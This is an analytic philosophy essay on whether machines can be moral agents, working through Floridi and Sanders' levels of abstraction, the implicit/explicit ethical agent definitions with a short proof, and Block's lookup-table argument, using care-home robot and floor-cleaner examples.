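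### A numerical threshold for the reminder robots

Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function* to decide whether an agent is good or evil. It takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level and returns another value, which for software can be a number. People agree on a tolerance beforehand, and the agent is morally good as long as the number never exceeds it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, a single violation makes an agent evil. Floridi proposes using the percentage of messages filtered wrongly for an email filter, and the distance between patients' actual and desired well-being for a futuristic hospital thermostat.

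The manager of the care home could design a threshold for the reminder robots. Suppose she looks at the last 200 times that a patient refused a dose. She counts the dangerous refusals for which the robot failed to alert a nurse (*m*), and the harmless ones for which it alerted a nurse needlessly, against the patient's wishes (*u*). If she considers a missed danger five times as bad as a needless alert, her function could be:

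score = (5*m* + *u*) / 200

A robot that missed 2 dangers and gave 12 needless alerts would score (10 + 12) / 200 = 0.11. If the tolerance is 0.15, the robot is morally good. A third missed danger would raise the score to 0.135, and a fourth would raise it to 0.16, which would make the robot evil.

Suppose the manager thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless alert. The original record then gives a score of (40 + 12) / 200 = 0.26, so the robot counts as evil although its behaviour hasn't changed. Floridi accepts that people must use ethical judgment to set the tolerance. But the manager also needs it to choose the weights, decide what to count, and perhaps decide which refusals were harmless. The threshold usefully makes her moral standard explicit, but she has to get that standard from somewhere else.

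In 2013, Floridi proposed as a general standard that an action is good if it decreases "metaphysical entropy" and evil if it increases it. By metaphysical entropy he means roughly the destruction or impoverishment of things that exist. The manager would struggle to tell from a log whether an action had increased or decreased it.

In situations where their verdicts are known to match, the three robots would get the same score for any refusals, so the threshold would not distinguish between them. But if their verdicts never change, none of them is adaptable at the manager's level, so none is an agent of any kind. The trained network learned from human carers only before it reached the ward, and it would have to keep learning there to qualify.

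### The matchbox machine that stops being an agent

Some programs keep learning, and whether they are adaptable can depend on how much the observer sees. Floridi's main example is MENACE, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays the move it stands for.

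When the game ends, the operator adjusts the number of beads in the boxes that the machine used. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made, so that it is less likely to repeat those moves. After a draw, the operator doubles those beads, and after a win, quadruples them. After enough games, MENACE never loses.

Floridi considers the machine at three levels:

1. Someone who watches a single game sees the machine respond to its opponent and choose moves unpredictably. It is interactive and autonomous, but one game cannot show that it learns.
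2. Someone who watches a long series of games sees its play improve. It now seems adaptable as well, which makes it an agent.
3. Someone who can also see the boxes and the operator's instructions finds that the instructions never change. Only the beads do, and they are part of the machine's state. At this level MENACE is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

The change between the first two levels is unsurprising. Floridi gives a similar case in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, where a single toss cannot show whether a coin is fair but many tosses can. The third level is stranger because extra information takes a property away. Someone who has watched the whole series and someone who has also seen inside the boxes could agree about every move in every game, but they differ over where the machine's state ends and its rules begin. If MENACE starts to open in the centre more often,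 this looks like a new rule to the first observer, while the second can count the beads and sees a new state under the old rule.

Floridi may not have to draw the line where he does. When he introduces adaptability, he notes that it may follow from the other two criteria if an agent's rules are part of its internal state and an observer can see them there. The beads in MENACE seem to fit this description, since they determine how likely each move is. If they count as part of the rule, the machine is adaptable even with its boxes open, but if only the operator's instructions count, it is not. Whether the machine is adaptable therefore depends on what the observer decides to call a rule, as well as on how much she can see.

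Floridi and Sanders extend the point to learning software in general. A customer without access to the code sees an agent, while someone who can read the code sees a program following fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders accept that these levels are "at variance". It seems to follow that a company could stop its program from being an agent for some customers by publishing the code. This would be very odd if agency were a property of the program itself, but less odd if calling the program an agent is a way of describing it for people with limited access.

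### A language model with fixed weights

A language model's weights are the numbers its developers set through training. These usually stay fixed during a conversation, and the model computes each new piece of text from the weights and the text so far. But its behaviour can change a lot as the conversation goes on. Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that, on her ward, a patient's own reasons for refusing medicine should count for more. Ten messages later, the assistant advises against an alert it would have recommended at the start.

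Someone who sees only one question and answer can tell that the assistant is interactive, but not whether it is adaptable. Its autonomy may depend on how people use it. An assistant that waits for each question seems to change only in response to its user, while one that works through a long task takes many steps after a single instruction. Someone who reads the whole conversation sees that the nurse's request changed how the assistant answers, so it appears adaptable. The developer sees that the weights stayed the same and the text got longer. If the text has the same role as the beads in MENACE, the model is neither adaptable nor an agent at the developer's level.

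The developer can reach this conclusion without understanding the weights, just by comparing the file before and after the conversation. MENACE's operator can read and explain its instructions, whereas the developer may know that the model's rule has not changed without being able to say what the rule is.

Whether the assistant seems adaptable also depends on how long someone observes it. If the nurse starts a new conversation and nothing carries over from the old one, the assistant will probably recommend the alert again. Over a year, the developer might replace the weights several times, partly in response to how people used the assistant. Even someone with full access to the files could call the assistant adaptable if they treated all these versions as one system.

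An assessor also has to decide whether the conversation text is part of the system or part of its environment. If it is part of the environment, the system is just a fixed set of weights that turns one text into another. It would then have hardly any changing state of its own, so it might fail the test of autonomy as well as adaptability. Floridi and Sanders's method helps because it requires people to state these choices, which they often leave unstated when they argue about whether a language model "learns" from its users.

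### Is the bar too low?

One of Floridi's own examples of an agent is SmartPaint, which looks like ordinary paint but changes its electrical properties when a structure vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. He counts it as an agent at a level of abstraction that includes both the vibrations and the electrical properties. He does not say that it is a moral agent, but an undetected fracture in a bridge could kill people, so paint on a bridge would seem to meet his definition of one. He does exclude most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, because he thinks they are not agents at any level.

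Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the common intuition that humans have a special relation to morality. But he does not return to the standard view, because it requires proof of freedom and consciousness that nobody can supply even for other people. He proposes that we ask how machines appear to us instead of what they really are.

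Like the functionalists, Coeckelbergh points out that people hold one another responsible without access to each other's minds. They also treat dogs and cats as if these had wills of their own. Even courts, in his view, judge responsibility by outward performance, since they have no access to what went on in a defendant's mind. He uses "virtual moral agency" and "virtual responsibility" for what people ascribe based on appearance. He thinks people are justified in ascribing both to machines to the extent that the machines appear similar to humans, and that the blame that follows should also be virtual.

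His account and Floridi's both rely on observable features, but they can classify the same machine in opposite ways. An email filter that learns is a moral agent on Floridi's account, though hardly anyone experiences it as one. A humanoid robot that follows a fixed script is not a moral agent on Floridi's account, because it cannot adapt, but it might well have virtual agency. The care home's software could gain virtual agency if its makers moved it from a box on the wall into a body with a face.

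Coeckelbergh could accept this, since he is interested in how people experience machines and respond to them. He also says that some perceptions are more adequate than others, but it is hard to explain why if we can only go by appearances, especially when a manufacturer has designed the appearance to win people's trust. Virtual agency seems more useful for understanding how people treat machines than for finding out which machines are moral agents, a question Coeckelbergh deliberately leaves open.

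Brey's term "moral factor" would let investigators trace a harm to an email filter or paint without weakening the criteria for moral agency. He thinks even future robots capable of moral deliberation will probably lack important features of human agents.

### Who chooses the level?

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also attacks the level of abstraction that Floridi and Sanders use for moral agents. It denies that any level is natural, and concludes that theirs is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality naturally. This is a fair criticism of some of Floridi's wording, since he says there are "natural" levels at which learning software is an agent.

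His main defence does not depend on natural levels, though. He says that people always choose a level for a reason, and that they have to justify this reason. He also warns against denying that a machine is a moral agent just because a more detailed description would trace its behaviour to its designer. Neuroscience might one day explain human behaviour in similar detail, and by the same reasoning there would be no moral agents.

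The defence works well when people agree on the purpose. Floridi and Sanders point out that society defines an acceptable driver by a driving test rather than by a list of required eyesight, response times and coordination. This is reasonable because nearly everyone wants drivers to be safe, and researchers can check whether those who pass have fewer accidents.

People want a concept of moral agency for several purposes. Floridi wants to identify and correct sources of harm even when no individual human is at fault, so it makes sense for him to choose a level of abstraction that leaves out mental states. Someone deciding whom to blame has good reason to include intentions. The method allows this, because an observable need not be something anyone can perceive or measure. Floridi in effect adds intentions himself when he moves from accountability to responsibility.

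## Can an outside observer tell built-in good behaviour from ethical reasoning?

A regulator who wants to know why a machine behaves well cannot always choose a level of abstraction that includes its code, because the manufacturer may keep the code secret or nobody may be able to interpret it. This makes it hard to apply Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, which depends on how a machine processes ethical information. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, try to redraw the distinction so that an outside observer could use it.

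They argue that if regulators had to examine a machine's internal logic, Moor's scheme would be a "non-starter" for regulation, because the machines that most need regulating are complex and opaque. They also say Moor doesn't make clear what "ethical" means. If it means following an ethical theory, it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to count as following one. They think a machine that is given a number for each outcome and picks the action with the highest number is not reasoning about utility. But a person who tries to apply utilitarianism and gets the sums wrong every time might still be a utilitarian.

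Their solution is to define "ethical" as whatever people expect of the machine in a particular situation. The assessor supplies these expectations and considers only how the machine relates to them. They keep one idea they find in Moor, that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it.

### Prediction without a guarantee

Informally, a machine has to meet two conditions to count as an explicit ethical agent in a given situation:

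1. People have identified a set of "ethical" actions in that situation, using a theory that partly predicts the machine's behaviour and predicts it better than any other known theory.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

The prediction condition excludes machines with no discernible idea of what is ethical, because such machines cannot be reasoning about it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a learning algorithm whose behaviour fits no ethical theory that anyone can state. They consider it autonomous enough, but not ethical enough, to be an explicit agent.

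They include the no-guarantee condition because they treat unpredictability as evidence of autonomy. They would call a robot an implicit agent, however good its behaviour, if engineers could list every state of its environment and prove that it never does anything wrong. An explicit agent is therefore one whose behaviour people can predict in general but cannot guarantee.

### The definitions and a short proof

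The formal version describes one situation at a time, so the same machine could be implicit in one and explicit in another. In the last column's example, adapted from the paper, a robotic floor cleaner finds a toddler in its way at the top of some stairs and can stop, take a detour or push past.

| Symbol | Meaning | Floor cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actions in the situation | Stop, detour, push |
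| Gβ | Actions the assessor regards as permitted | Stop, detour |
| ∼β | Links actions the assessor regards as ethically equivalent | Links stop and detour |
| Gα | Actions the machine regards as permitted | Stop, detour |
| ∼α | Links actions the machine regards as ethically equivalent | Links stop and detour |
| C | Actions that would show the machine is defective | Depends on the guarantee |

The definitions assume that, under the assessor's expectations, any action equivalent to a permitted action is also permitted, and that no permitted action counts as a defect (C ∩ Gβ = ∅).

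**Definition 1.** A machine is *implicitly ethical* at A if:

- (a) x ∼β y for all x and y in Gα. The assessor sees no ethical difference between any of the actions that the machine regards as permitted.
- (b) A \ Gα = C. The actions that the machine does not regard as permitted are exactly the ones that would show a defect.
- (c) Gα ⊆ Gβ. Everything the machine regards as permitted really is permitted, according to the assessor.

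**Definition 2.** A machine is *explicitly ethical* at A if:

- (a) whenever x is in Gα and x ∼β y, y is also in Gα. The machine never permits one action and forbids another that the assessor regards as equivalent.
- (b) whenever x is in Gβ and x ∼α y, y is also in Gβ. The machine never treats a permitted action as equivalent to a forbidden one.
- (c) (A \ Gβ) \ C ≠ ∅. There is at least one forbidden action that would not show a defect.

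No machine can meet both definitions in the same situation. Suppose one did. By 2(c), some action z is in neither Gβ nor C. Since z is not in C, 1(b) implies that z is in Gα. By 1(c), z is then in Gβ, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses only 1(b), 1(c) and 2(c). It does not use the conditions about which actions the machine groups together, although those are the ones meant to capture ethical discernment.

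### The same floor cleaner with and without a guarantee

If the manufacturer guarantees that the floor cleaner will never push a child, pushing would show a defect, so C = {push}. The robot regards stopping and detouring as permitted, and the assessor agrees and considers them equivalent. The only other action, pushing, is in C, so the robot meets Definition 1. It fails Definition 2 because the guarantee covers the only forbidden action, which leaves nothing to satisfy 2(c).

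If the manufacturer sells the same robot without the guarantee, C is empty. The robot then no longer meets 1(b), because it classes pushing as forbidden but pushing would not show a defect. It does meet Definition 2, because it groups the actions exactly as the assessor does and might do something forbidden that would not show a defect.

Both versions of the floor cleaner run the same code and may behave identically for years, but the guaranteed version is an implicit agent and the other is explicit. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe an implicit agent as unable to discern ethical differences between actions, yet the guaranteed version discerns as much as the other one. Definition 1 allows this because it does not include the machine's own equivalences (∼α).

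Some robots fall into neither class. Suppose a robot's very cautious model classifies only stopping as permitted. The robot isn't implicit, because 1(b) would require detouring to be a defect, but the assessor permits detouring and permitted actions cannot be defects. It isn't explicit either, because it permits stopping and forbids the equivalent detour. Leaving detours out of A because the robot will never take one would avoid this result, but the same reasoning would remove pushing from the guaranteed robot's options, leaving nothing for the guarantee to cover.

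The definitions also make implicit agency impossible whenever the permitted actions differ ethically. Conditions 1(b) and 1(c), together with the rule that permitted actions are not defects, imply that Gα and Gβ are the same set. Condition 1(a) requires everything in that set to be equivalent. If the assessor thinks stopping and detouring are both permitted but stopping is kinder to a nervous child, no guarantee could make the floor cleaner an implicit agent.

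### What the guarantee measures

The classification depends on what counts as a guarantee. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues first describe C as the set of actions that would break the manufacturer's promise, and then as whatever people can explain as a defect. If C depends on promises, the manufacturer's lawyers could change the robot's classification. If it depends on explanations, the classification could change when investigators learn more about the robot. On the most charitable reading, a guarantee has to rest on good evidence, such as a proof. The definitions would then classify machines by whether people can vouch for them.

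This is useful to know, but whether a machine reasons about ethics is a separate question. ETHAN, a program that chooses emergency plans for unmanned aircraft, shows the difference. A separate planner proposes plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it would violate, such as not colliding with people. ETHAN then applies a policy that ranks these concerns by seriousness. It prefers the plan whose violations are less serious or, if they are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations.

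ETHAN's makers verified it by model checking, which works through every possible execution of a model of a system. They replaced the planner with a component that generated labels at random, so that the check covered every combination. They confirmed that ETHAN only chose a plan that violated an ethical concern if the alternatives were worse.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite ETHAN in a footnote as an example of an implicit agent. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, count it as explicit because it reasons about ethical concepts. So do Dennis and Slavkovik in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, published later that year. Marija Slavkovik helped build ETHAN and co-wrote the 2018 definitions, so the disagreement isn't due to unfamiliarity with the code. Those definitions would never classify a machine that knows what is right and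 cannot do wrong, as in the later paper's title, as explicit.

The two classifications might be reconcilable. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept that people could verify an explicit agent by guaranteeing that it always takes certain considerations into account, rather than that it never performs certain actions. The result about ETHAN is arguably a guarantee of this kind, since it concerns how the program chooses between labelled plans. If the planner labelled a plan wrongly, ETHAN could follow its policy perfectly and still steer an aircraft into someone. But the formal definitions do not cover guarantees about considerations, because C contains only actions.

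A guarantee about a model may also fail in the real world. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a check on a consequence engine like the one in Winfield's robot. The researchers modelled the robot on a five-by-five grid and calculated how likely it was to rescue a person in danger. Their results differed greatly from the experimental results, largely because the modelled environment was so different from the laboratory.

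*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines explicitly ethical systems as those that consider right and wrong when making decisions. It concludes that because these systems are not full moral agents, developers have to ensure that the systems' reasoning is ethical, and so need some way to verify it. This makes a verified explicit agent something to aim for. Under the 2018 definitions, however, verifying that an explicit agent will never do anything forbidden would make it an implicit agent or leave it in neither class.

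Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, cite the 2018 distinction but connect it to how engineers build machines. They treat any machine that applies a pre-specified moral theory as implicit "by definition", and any machine that learns its ethics as explicit. This doesn't follow from the formal definitions. The care home's trained network learned from examples, but if its developer had tested it in every situation and it was always right, the developer could guarantee its behaviour, and the network would be as implicit as the robot with stored answers. If the developer had checked only 1,000 situations, the network could be implicit in those and perhaps explicit in the other 24 until someone tested them.

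It would be clearer to report separately whether a machine groups actions as we do and whether anyone can guarantee what it will do. Either can be true without the other, and ETHAN shows that both can be true of the same machine.

### When nobody can extract the machine's categories

The floor-cleaner example stipulates which actions the robot classes as permitted or equivalent. For many real machines, nobody knows this. If no categorisation can be "distilled" from the machine, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues set α = β and Gα = ∅ by default. This seems to mean that the machine has the same equivalences as the assessor and classes no action as permitted.

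An uninterpretable machine therefore comes very close to being explicit by default. It meets 2(a) trivially, because there is nothing in Gα to check. It meets 2(b) because its equivalences are the assessor's own, and the assessor never treats a permitted action as equivalent to a forbidden one. The only remaining condition is 2(c), which it meets if the manufacturer has left at least one forbidden action out of the guarantee.

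The formal definitions classify a floor cleaner as explicitly ethical if it picks one of its three actions at random and its manufacturer promises nothing. No ethical categories can be extracted from it, so the default applies. This is the opposite of the informal verdict on the learning algorithm that fits no theory. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also discuss a floor cleaner that cannot reason about toddlers on stairs and whose maker cannot guarantee their safety. They would have the maker mark it as implicitly ethical and tell customers to supervise it, but the formal definitions make it explicitly ethical if nobody can extract any categories from it.

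Requiring an explicit agent to regard at least one action as permitted would be a simple repair, but it could disqualify an agent for recognising a moral dilemma. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) gives a formal account of moral theories in which a theory may permit no action in some situations, which it calls moral dilemmas. Suppose that everything the floor cleaner could do would injure a child, and that the assessor regards every action as forbidden. The repair would disqualify a robot that recognised this, because its permitted set would be empty, while a robot that thought it was fine to push the child could still qualify.

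Another repair is to assume that an uninterpretable machine treats all its actions as ethically equivalent. It would then make no ethical distinction between stopping and pushing, and would fail 2(b) because only one of them is permitted. This repair works in ordinary situations and fits the idea that the machine lacks discernment, but it still fails in a dilemma, where no action is permitted and 2(b) has nothing to rule out.

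The best option is probably to drop the default and apply Definition 2 only to machines from which someone has extracted a categorisation that predicts their behaviour. This puts the informal prediction condition back into the formal definition, and it distinguishes a machine that classes nothing as permissible from one we know nothing about. The drawback is that a machine's classification would then depend on our knowledge in two opposing ways. An uninterpretable machine could be reclassified as explicit once we had better tools for interpreting it, and then as implicit once we had better tools for verifying it.

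Even after this repair, a machine can be explicit and thoroughly bad. A floor cleaner that grouped actions exactly as the assessor does, but considered only pushing permissible, would meet Definition 2 if there were no guarantee. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept such results because they want to know whether a machine can tell actions apart. They also point out that an agent that understands our expectations and violates them may be more culpable than one that never understood them.

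### Theories that agree about every action

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues aim to describe machines from an outside observer's perspective, but an observer can get very little of what their definitions require by watching a machine. The assessor supplies the permitted actions and their equivalences, and the manufacturer supplies the guarantee. They say the machine's own perspective may in practice be its developer's.

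Suppose an observer watches the floor cleaner meet a toddler 100 times. The cleaner stops 70 times, takes a detour 30 times and never pushes the toddler. It may rule out pushing altogether, or it may push only when a detour would take more than a minute, a situation that has not yet come up. The record also does not show whether the cleaner treats stopping and detouring as ethically equivalent or chooses between them to save its battery.

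They concede that judgments based only on behaviour will be "somewhat arbitrary". They give the example of a self-driving car programmed to avoid crashing into people whenever possible. We should not conclude that the car considers it right to risk a passenger's life to save a pedestrian's, because it is only responding to code. But an observer who had seen only the car's behaviour could not see this code. The observer might find that an ethical theory predicts the behaviour very well, and might be unable to guarantee that the car will always comply. To this observer, the car would seem to meet both informal conditions.

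Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik call this "ethical imitation" and expect it to be common. Part of their explanation is that any finite number of observations fits many ethical theories. They also draw on Dietrich and List, whose argument is stronger because it applies even to someone who knows every verdict in every possible situation.

Dietrich and List call a theory's verdicts about which actions are permissible in each situation its *deontic content*. They represent the theory itself as two parts that together produce those verdicts. One part specifies which properties of the actions matter in each situation, and the other specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. Two theories can differ in these parts but have the same deontic content. For example, Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories reach essentially the same recommendations, like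 climbers going up different sides of the same mountain.

Two moral theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. Suppose that under one theory, only safety matters on a hospital ward and only the patient's wishes matter in the patient's own home. Under another, the same thing matters everywhere, which is whether an action serves the value that comes first in its setting (safety on a ward, the patient's wishes at home). The two theories would give the same verdict in every case where a patient refuses medication. Dietrich and List prove that, within the large class of theories that their framework covers, any theory on which different things matter in different situations has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts but on which the same things always matter. No record of verdicts could reveal which of the two a machine was using.

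An observer can still learn something about reasons from verdicts. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she can politely take the medium one. If the big slice is gone, she can't, because the medium slice is now the biggest. A theory that ranked the slices only by their own features could not produce both verdicts. An observer who changes the options can therefore rule out some explanations, such as that the guest just likes medium slices best.

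How much an observer can rule out depends on which properties could plausibly matter. If any property is allowed, a theory can fit any set of verdicts by using a single property for each action, that of being that particular action in that particular situation. Dietrich and List consider this way of representing verdicts unilluminating. It still matters for machines, because the care-home robot with a table of stored answers works in much this way.

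This argument causes a problem for the prediction condition, which requires a theory that predicts the machine's behaviour better than all other known theories. If two known theories always recommend the same actions, neither can predict better than the other. No machine could therefore meet the condition as stated once someone had thought of an equivalent to the theory that predicts it best. Comparing sets of permitted actions instead of theories would fix this, since equivalent theories permit the same actions. But meeting the condition would then show nothing about the machine's reasons.

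Moor's preferred test was to ask the machine for its reasons. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that a machine with an advanced "rationalisation engine" could give ethical reasons for almost anything it did, and that these might have nothing to do with what caused its behaviour. They conclude that reasons are "no guide to us at all".

A machine may report its actual reason for an action even when other reasons would also fit. GenEth, the Andersons' system for analysing ethical dilemmas, explains a choice by stating how the two options compared on features such as harm and autonomy, and citing the principle it applied. Dennis and Fisher report that in one case study, this principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions and specified which option to prefer in each. The explanation is informative because it refers to the same regions that GenEth uses to decide, but an observer can only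 know this by knowing how GenEth works.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik say that the causal chain that produced the behaviour is what matters when we analyse a harm. This brings them closer to Moor, whom they had criticised for looking inside the machine. They could reply that they only want to know whether a machine's behaviour is *consistent* with explicit ethical agency, which an outsider can often establish. But establishing this is a much weaker result than showing that the machine reasons about ethics.

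### Defects and bad decisions

The distinction matters to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues mainly because it affects what happens after a machine harms someone. A toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, not attempted murder, and product liability rules can deal with the case even if the toaster is intelligent enough to give dietary advice. They think the same is true of every implicit agent, because the machine was supposed to be unable to cause the harm, so causing it is evidence of a defect.

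An explicit agent relies on its own decisions to meet people's expectations, so a harmful action does not show that anything is broken. If a floor cleaner that can reason about toddlers pushes one down the stairs, it may have had a good excuse, or it may have chosen worse than people were entitled to expect. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would judge the machine's behaviour directly, by something closer to a standard of due care. They suggest that liability might fall on the company that made the ethical reasoning component, or on the machine as a proxy for several stakeholders. They conclude that existing rules can be expected to work only for implicit agents.

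Dennis and Slavkovik think it is better to build only implicit agents where possible, because developers can then assess a machine's moral choices while they are building it. But Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik doubt that this is still possible in general. It would require tight restrictions on machine learning, and important norms are often too vague to apply without judgment. For example, a self-driving car might have to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

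Another option is strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if no one was at fault. They accept that this might work legally, perhaps by treating machines as legal persons for convenience and spreading the costs among stakeholders. But they object that it would discourage companies from developing explicit agents. It would also give companies little reason to be transparent, since a court that does not have to find fault has less need to examine how the machine works.

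The case for a new standard is strongest for machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee. It is weaker if the boundary depends on what makers are willing to promise. In that case, if the manufacturer of the floor cleaner withdrew its guarantee, the same push down the stairs would count as a bad decision by the robot instead of a defect. Companies could then avoid product liability by promising less, or by avoiding tests that would allow them to promise more. To prevent this, a court would have to determine what the company could have guaranteed with reasonable effort, which would probably require access to the code.

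## Why might two machines that behave alike differ as moral agents?

Supporters of process-based accounts object that classifying machines by their observable features neglects how their behaviour comes about, and so puts very different machines in the same class. They think anyone who wants to know whether a machine is a moral agent has to examine more than its record of behaviour. A court has to do the same to determine what a manufacturer could have guaranteed.

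The objection combines two complaints that need different answers. The first, a *coverage gap*, is that a record of behaviour is nearly always incomplete, so two machines with the same record might act differently later. The second, a *process gap*, is that two machines could give the same verdict in every possible situation but reach it in different ways. The process gap matters only if the process is important in itself, and not just as a clue to what the machine will do next.

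### Sixteen million rules that fit the record

The three care-home robots show how large a coverage gap can be. Their ten features allow 1,024 situations, and in each one a robot either alerts the nurse or does not. A complete rule gives a verdict for every situation, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each new situation that someone observes eliminates half of the remaining rules, because half of them give the opposite verdict there. After 1,000 different situations, the number of rules that still fit the record is:

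2¹⁰²⁴ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216

These rules all give the same results in the situations the robots have faced so far. For the other 24 situations, they cover every possible combination of results, from alerting the nurse in all 24 to alerting the nurse in none.

The figure of 16.8 million rules makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of those rules follow no sensible pattern in the unseen cases. Someone who had watched a robot get 1,000 cases right would reasonably expect it to get most of the others right too, but only by assuming that the mechanism behind those verdicts treats similar situations alike.

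The assumption is safe for the robot with weighted duties, because it applies the same weights in every case. It is much less safe for the robot with stored answers, because each row of its table is independent of the others. If someone made a typing error in one of the 24 unused rows, checking the other rows would not reveal it. A trained network usually treats similar inputs similarly, but its developer may not know where the exceptions are.

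The mechanism is therefore evidence about which rule a machine follows. The developer could read the weights and work out the 24 missing verdicts without waiting for any patients to refuse their medicine. In a case this small, she could also run the 24 situations through each robot. Knowing the mechanism is much more useful when there are too many situations to run. Thirty yes-or-no features would allow more than a billion situations, and 300 would allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

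The calculation also assumes that only the ten features affect the verdicts. Suppose the network also receives the time of day and treats refusals at night differently. Then there are 2,048 situations, and a record of 1,000 daytime refusals covers less than half of them.

Assessors may not think of every feature that affects a machine's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". An assessor listing the morally relevant features of a dilemma would be unlikely to include these labels.

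### The machine that looks everything up

Now suppose the developer tests the three robots in all 1,024 possible situations, nothing else affects their verdicts, and they agree every time. The robots then compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input, but one of them still does it by looking up answers in a table.

The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the idea that a being is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He imagined a machine holding a typed conversation with a judge for a limited time, such as an hour. The judge can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers write and store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds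 a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have typed so far, and prints the next line.

Block described a machine that would converse as well as an intelligent person for an hour by retrieving replies its programmers had chosen. He thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because only the programmers used intelligence, when they decided which replies made sense. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

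Block accepted that nobody could build such a machine, but he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. The practical impossibility still matters to an assessor. If a robot copes well with situations that have 300 relevant features, including many situations that nobody prepared it for, it cannot be looking up a stored answer to each one, so its behaviour reveals something about its process. Block's argument proves that a machine can behave sensibly without processing information intelligently, but not that this happens often. It could easily happen in the care home only because the table there has just 1,024 rows, which would fit on about 20 sheets of paper.

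Block ruled out only some processes, including looking everything up, and did not say that an intelligent machine has to think as people do. A process-based account of moral agency could likewise exclude the robot with stored answers without requiring a human brain, but it would have to explain what its table of answers lacks.

One difference is in how the robots can be changed. Suppose the care home wants them to consider an eleventh feature, whether the patient has signed a statement refusing the drug. The makers of the table have to fill in 1,024 more rows. The makers of the robot with weighted duties only have to decide how much such a statement adds to its score for respecting the patient's choices. Increasing the weight of that duty could also change many verdicts at once, while editing a row changes only one.

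An assessor who is allowed to modify the robots could therefore tell them apart, even though their verdicts match in every situation. This is a good reason for an engineer to prefer the weighted duties, but it doesn't yet explain why the robot that has them would be more of a moral agent.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Kant's account of duty suggests one explanation. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers fair prices because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not from duty, and Kant denies that his honesty has moral worth.

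Part of the complaint against the shopkeeper is that his honesty may not extend to every situation, since he might start cheating if it became profitable. But suppose he lives in a town where cheating could never be profitable, so he would be honest in every situation he could face. Many people would still think he deserves less credit than a shopkeeper who is honest because the customers have a right to fair treatment. If they are right, the process behind an agent's behaviour matters even when it makes no difference to what the agent does.

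Philosophers disagree about which process makes an agent deserve moral credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn can deserve credit for helping Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes he is doing wrong, because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits defends a related view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), that an action has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. Paulina Sliwa argues for a stricter condition in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), that the agent must want to do what is right and know that the action is right. Huck doesn't meet it because he doesn't know that helping Jim is right.

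None of these accounts fits the care-home robots easily. The robot that looks up stored answers in a table does, in one sense, respond to the danger to the patient. If the missed dose had been harmless, it would have read a different row and might not have alerted the nurse. Because all three robots compute the same function, their verdicts depend on danger in exactly the same way, so asking whether a robot would have acted differently without the danger cannot distinguish them.

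They differ in how danger affects the verdict. The robot with weighted duties counts danger in favour of an alert in every situation and weighs it against whatever counts on the other side. This is at least similar to treating danger as a reason. In the table, danger only helps to pick out a row. Someone who follows Markovits could find this difference important if she is willing to say that a robot has reasons of its own. Someone who thinks credit requires caring about the patient would deny credit to all three.

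Kant's shopkeeper is a moral agent, and we could blame him if he cheated, even though his honesty has no moral worth. So showing that the robot with stored answers deserves no credit for its alerts doesn't show that it isn't a moral agent. That conclusion requires the further premise that a moral agent must be *able* to act for the right reasons, even if it often fails to. The premise is plausible, since the shopkeeper, unlike a table of stored answers, could have been honest for his customers' sake. But a functionalist would reject it because it makes moral agency depend on more than behaviour.

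### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test, a way to assess machines without settling such questions. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes it as a way to judge whether an automated moral agent is a success. Alan Turing's original test of 1950 tests whether a judge can tell a machine from a human in conversation. The moral version limits the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which answers came from it.

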